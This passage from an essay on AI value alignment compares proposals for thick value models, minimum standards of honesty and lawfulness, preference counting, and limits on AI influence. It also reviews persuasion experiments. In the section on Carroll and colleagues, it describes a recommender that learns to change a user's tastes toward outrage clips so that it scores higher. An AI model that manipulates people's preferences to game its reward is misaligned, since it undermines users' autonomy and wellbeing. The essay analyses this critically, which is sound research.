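Edelman and colleagues also argue that correcting the AI system alone would achieve little. For example, someone joins a social network because she wants closer friendships. The recommender system records how long she stays, the company counts daily users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure reflects what she wanted less than the one before. An engineer could make the recommender follow the company's goal perfectly without helping her form closer friendships. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose *full-stack alignment*, which means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them together with what people value. Of the proposals here, this is the closest to Dewey, since it treats companies and markets as things that people can redesign when those institutions form desires badly.

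Some researchers want to guide AI systems with *thick models of value*, which are structured descriptions of what people care about, including their reasons and shared norms. Such a model could represent a good like trust in a community, which nobody can have alone, as Taylor argued of a shared language. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant finds out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They prefer thick models to the written principles that some companies now use to guide their AI, because a plain-English list can mix values with slogans and gives little help in cases its writers did not foresee.

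Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but doesn't determine what people say. The project is less neutral than this comparison suggests, because they want to count love and responsibility as values but not fads or addictions. A man who says that gambling makes his life worth living would object. The researchers would settle such cases by asking which changes in their values people would endorse on reflection. Friedman's obedient wife is a problem for this test, because her upbringing produced both her desire and her approval of it. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

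### A floor beneath local values

Kazeev and Phan agree that institutions form values, but argue that those values also sustain the institutions. Where officials give jobs to relatives, a young man who relies on merit will probably fail, so he sensibly asks his uncle for help. Once everybody expects people to rely on relatives, a firm that trusts strangers looks foolish, and the expectation can outlast a reform of the rules. An AI assistant that follows local preferences would help him write to his uncle. If it did so for millions of users, it would strengthen the arrangement that gave them those preferences.

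They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. Similar beliefs are common in rich countries too, with 68 per cent of Europeans agreeing that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But these are mostly beliefs about how society works, and someone can hold them while hating the system. The young man may be making a sensible bargain, as Baber said of the women in Nussbaum's examples. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable, which is better evidence about values.

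In another of Kazeev and Phan's examples, roughly 80 per cent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. A model that copied parents' behaviour would favour hitting children far more than one that copied their opinions. So Kazeev and Phan's argument is strong against learning from what people do under bad institutions, but weaker against learning from what people say they want.

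They propose a fixed minimum standard instead of aggregated preferences. An assistant should solve the user's problem competently while being accurate, honest and lawful, and it must not break any of these three limits to be more useful. Beyond that standard, it should adapt to local customs and to genuine differences over, for example, how much people owe their parents. The man with the elderly father could therefore get different advice in different countries, but the assistant would not help with a bribe in any of them.

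Critics say the minimum standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are a product of Western history. Kazeev and Phan answer that these standards don't depend on anyone's approval. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on whether the model's statements match what it represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. As with Nussbaum's list of capabilities, an origin in one culture doesn't make the standards wrong. But Kazeev and Phan admit that committing to them is still a choice.

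The floor of commitments that Kazeev and Phan propose also excludes less than they suggest. It is meant to keep an assistant from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation. Yet hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries have laws against same-sex relations. Courts could apply such laws quite predictably, and an assistant could follow them without lying. Kazeev and Phan could reply that competent advice takes account of the harm to the child, but they let users decide which results count. To rule these practices out, they would need a view about how people should treat one another, which is the kind of value the floor was meant to avoid.

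### The case for counting preferences

Defenders of counting individual preferences can start from that difficulty, since the people who write a floor or a grammar of values were shaped by their upbringing too. If nobody's standards are free of custom, it seems fair to give everyone's preferences equal weight, as elections do regardless of where voters' opinions came from. Users also know things about their lives that designers don't, which was Hayek's objection to central boards and Dewey's to officials. People who dislike the result can change it at the next count.

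Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often supported unjust rules, and that in practice the ratings come from whichever people a company could afford to reach. The second objection is serious, because in Smart and colleagues' review, 77 per cent of the papers that used human raters did not state how many there were. But it applies to the sample rather than to counting itself, and a company could ask a proper sample.

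A democratic process could also ask people about rules instead of answers. Kazeev and Phan report that people say they want accurate and honest assistants but reward agreement when they compare two answers. A vote on how assistants should behave might therefore produce many of the same minimum standards, with an authority that no company has. This seems to me the strongest form of the democratic argument, because it lets people endorse a standard under which assistants will sometimes tell them they are wrong.

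Counting people's preferences also has problems. Suppose three equally large groups vote on rules A, B and C. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Every rule loses to another, so the winner depends on the voting procedure. A count also records only what people want at the time, which may change later, partly because of the assistant they chose.

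### Assistants that hold people to their past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values from the past. Experience pulls each person towards the values that work best in current conditions. The assistant pulls her back towards its own picture of her, which is always slightly out of date. If conditions change at a steady speed, she ends up a fixed distance behind them:

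*lag = speed of change × (a + u) ÷ (u × w)*

Here *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from experience. With the simulations' default settings (*a* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), her lag is 40 times the speed of change, compared with 20 times if she had no assistant. If the assistant updated five times as fast, her lag would fall to 24 times the speed of change.

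Institutions may in turn follow what people currently want, so people who change slowly will slow their institutions down. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn from experience, Tomašev and colleagues' formula implies that society changes at one half of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, or one third with the assistants. They call this "double stagnation". In another version, the developers' own values influence every user, which makes different communities more alike even if they have little contact. That would be a drawback of any floor that went beyond facts and honesty.

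These results come from equations and include no data from real users. The assistant in the main model can only pull people towards their past, so slowing them down was almost the only effect it could have. The model also defines the best values as those that fit current conditions. The values of Marcuse's resisters did not fit their conditions, and in a society that is turning fascist, lagging behind may be right. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resistance is sometimes morally necessary. But they suggest an assistant that weakens its pull whenever a user's values stop fitting current conditions, which means it would also weaken its pull on the resisters.

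### When a system changes the preferences that judge it

An assistant can also move people towards something new. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave a formal description of this. Engineers usually model a system's task as a series of steps. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed rule gives the system a reward. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on a parameter, θ, which stands for what the person currently wants. The chance of each outcome then has the form:

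*T(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)*

A single action can change both the world and the standard, θ, by which the person judges it. The same event may earn a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another.

Suppose an app chooses one video for a woman on each of two evenings. At first she would rate a documentary 6 and a clip of strangers arguing 3. If she watches such a clip on the first evening, her taste changes, and by the second she would rate a documentary 1 and such a clip 10.

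| Which taste gives the points | Two documentaries | Two clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her original taste | 6 + 6 = **12** | 3 + 3 = **6** |
| Her taste on each evening | 6 + 6 = **12** | 3 + 10 = **13** |
| Her taste at the end | 6 + 6 = **12** | 10 + 10 = **20** |

Showing her the clips scores higher whenever her later taste counts. If engineers train the app on how much she enjoys each video at the time, showing the clips loses 3 points on the first evening but gains 4 on the second. The app can learn to do this without anyone intending it, as long as the training tries both sequences on enough people and keeps the one that scores higher. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods may systematically reward questionable influence in this way.

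But the numbers don't show that the influence is bad. If the table had comics in place of documentaries and Jane Austen in place of clips, it would describe the influence of a good teacher. To distinguish the teacher's influence from the app's, we would need tests like those used for the three mothers, which the scores don't include.

Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every taste involved. If doing nothing means leaving the woman with her documentaries, the rule forbids the clips, because by her original taste they score 6 points and the documentaries score 12. It forbids Austen for the same reason. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing.

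### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence is unavoidable and often good. They cite Dewey on ends-in-view and divide preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, commitments about what sort of person to be, and general values. Their proposal is to let a system serve people's wellbeing, as best it can estimate this, within five limits:

- it should not create lasting conflict between the layers;
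- the person should endorse the result afterwards;
- her preferences should not change too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise;
- the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate;
- when the system's estimate of what she wants is uncertain, it should keep her options open.

Requiring the woman to endorse the change afterwards would not rule out the app, because by the second evening she gives the clips 20 points. Harmony between the layers is not always a good sign either. Friedman's obedient wife would have had less inner conflict if someone had rid her of her reluctance to wash the dishes, but that reluctance may have been the best thing she had. The limit on factual error is easier to defend. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that mistaken theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting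 these theories changes what they want. But this limit would not rule out the app either, because the clips need not contain anything false.

The remaining test is the limit on how far preferences may move. If we add up the changes, the woman's preferences have moved by 12 points, 5 for documentaries and 7 for clips. With a limit of 4, the app would have to stop. The Austen case would also fail if we compared the pupil with one left alone. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. If a tutor would have produced the same change, the distance is zero and the Austen case passes.

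Whether an influence counts as good or bad therefore depends mostly on what it is compared with, and Kanwal and Tran leave open both that choice and the size of every limit. They acknowledge that a comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. Whoever makes these choices will be deciding which changes in other people are acceptable, and Dewey would have wanted the users to take part in that decision.

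### What the experiments measured

Most experiments on AI influence have measured opinions and beliefs, including three that Tomašev and colleagues summarise. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to write with language models that favoured particular opinions, and found that this shifted the writers' own views. Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 basic demographic facts about the people it debated, and it was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that brief conversations with an AI reduced deeply held belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

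The conspiracy result is the best evidence here of a lasting effect, but it is about belief, and a man who stops thinking the moon landings were fake need not want anything new. In the writing experiment, people's views may have shifted because the model gave them arguments, or because they came to agree with what they had written. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to prefer an option after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence may likewise come to think of the opinion it expresses as his own. It would be useful to tell him afterwards that the model favoured one side and see whether he still held the opinion.

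Older experiments on social media come somewhat closer to showing effects on what people want. In one that Kanwal and Tran cite, researchers altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw and shifted the emotions they expressed. Researchers can detect even a tiny effect in a sample that large, and they measured emotions in posts rather than desires. In another experiment, people gave up Facebook for a time before the 2018 American elections. They followed less news, became less polarised and reported greater wellbeing. At least part of their earlier polarisation therefore seems to have depended on continuing to use the site.

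None of these experiments shows that an AI system has lastingly changed what people want. Researchers could find out by taking an assistant away from people who have used it for a year and applying the same tests as for the woman whose office paid her to cycle.

As with the Israeli investors, an experiment on scattered individuals would miss effects on custom. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that generative AI tools improve each person's creative work while making different people's work more alike. A researcher who assessed one writer at a time would have found only the improvement. Comparing whole schools or towns would reveal more, but this will become harder as fewer places lack AI assistants.
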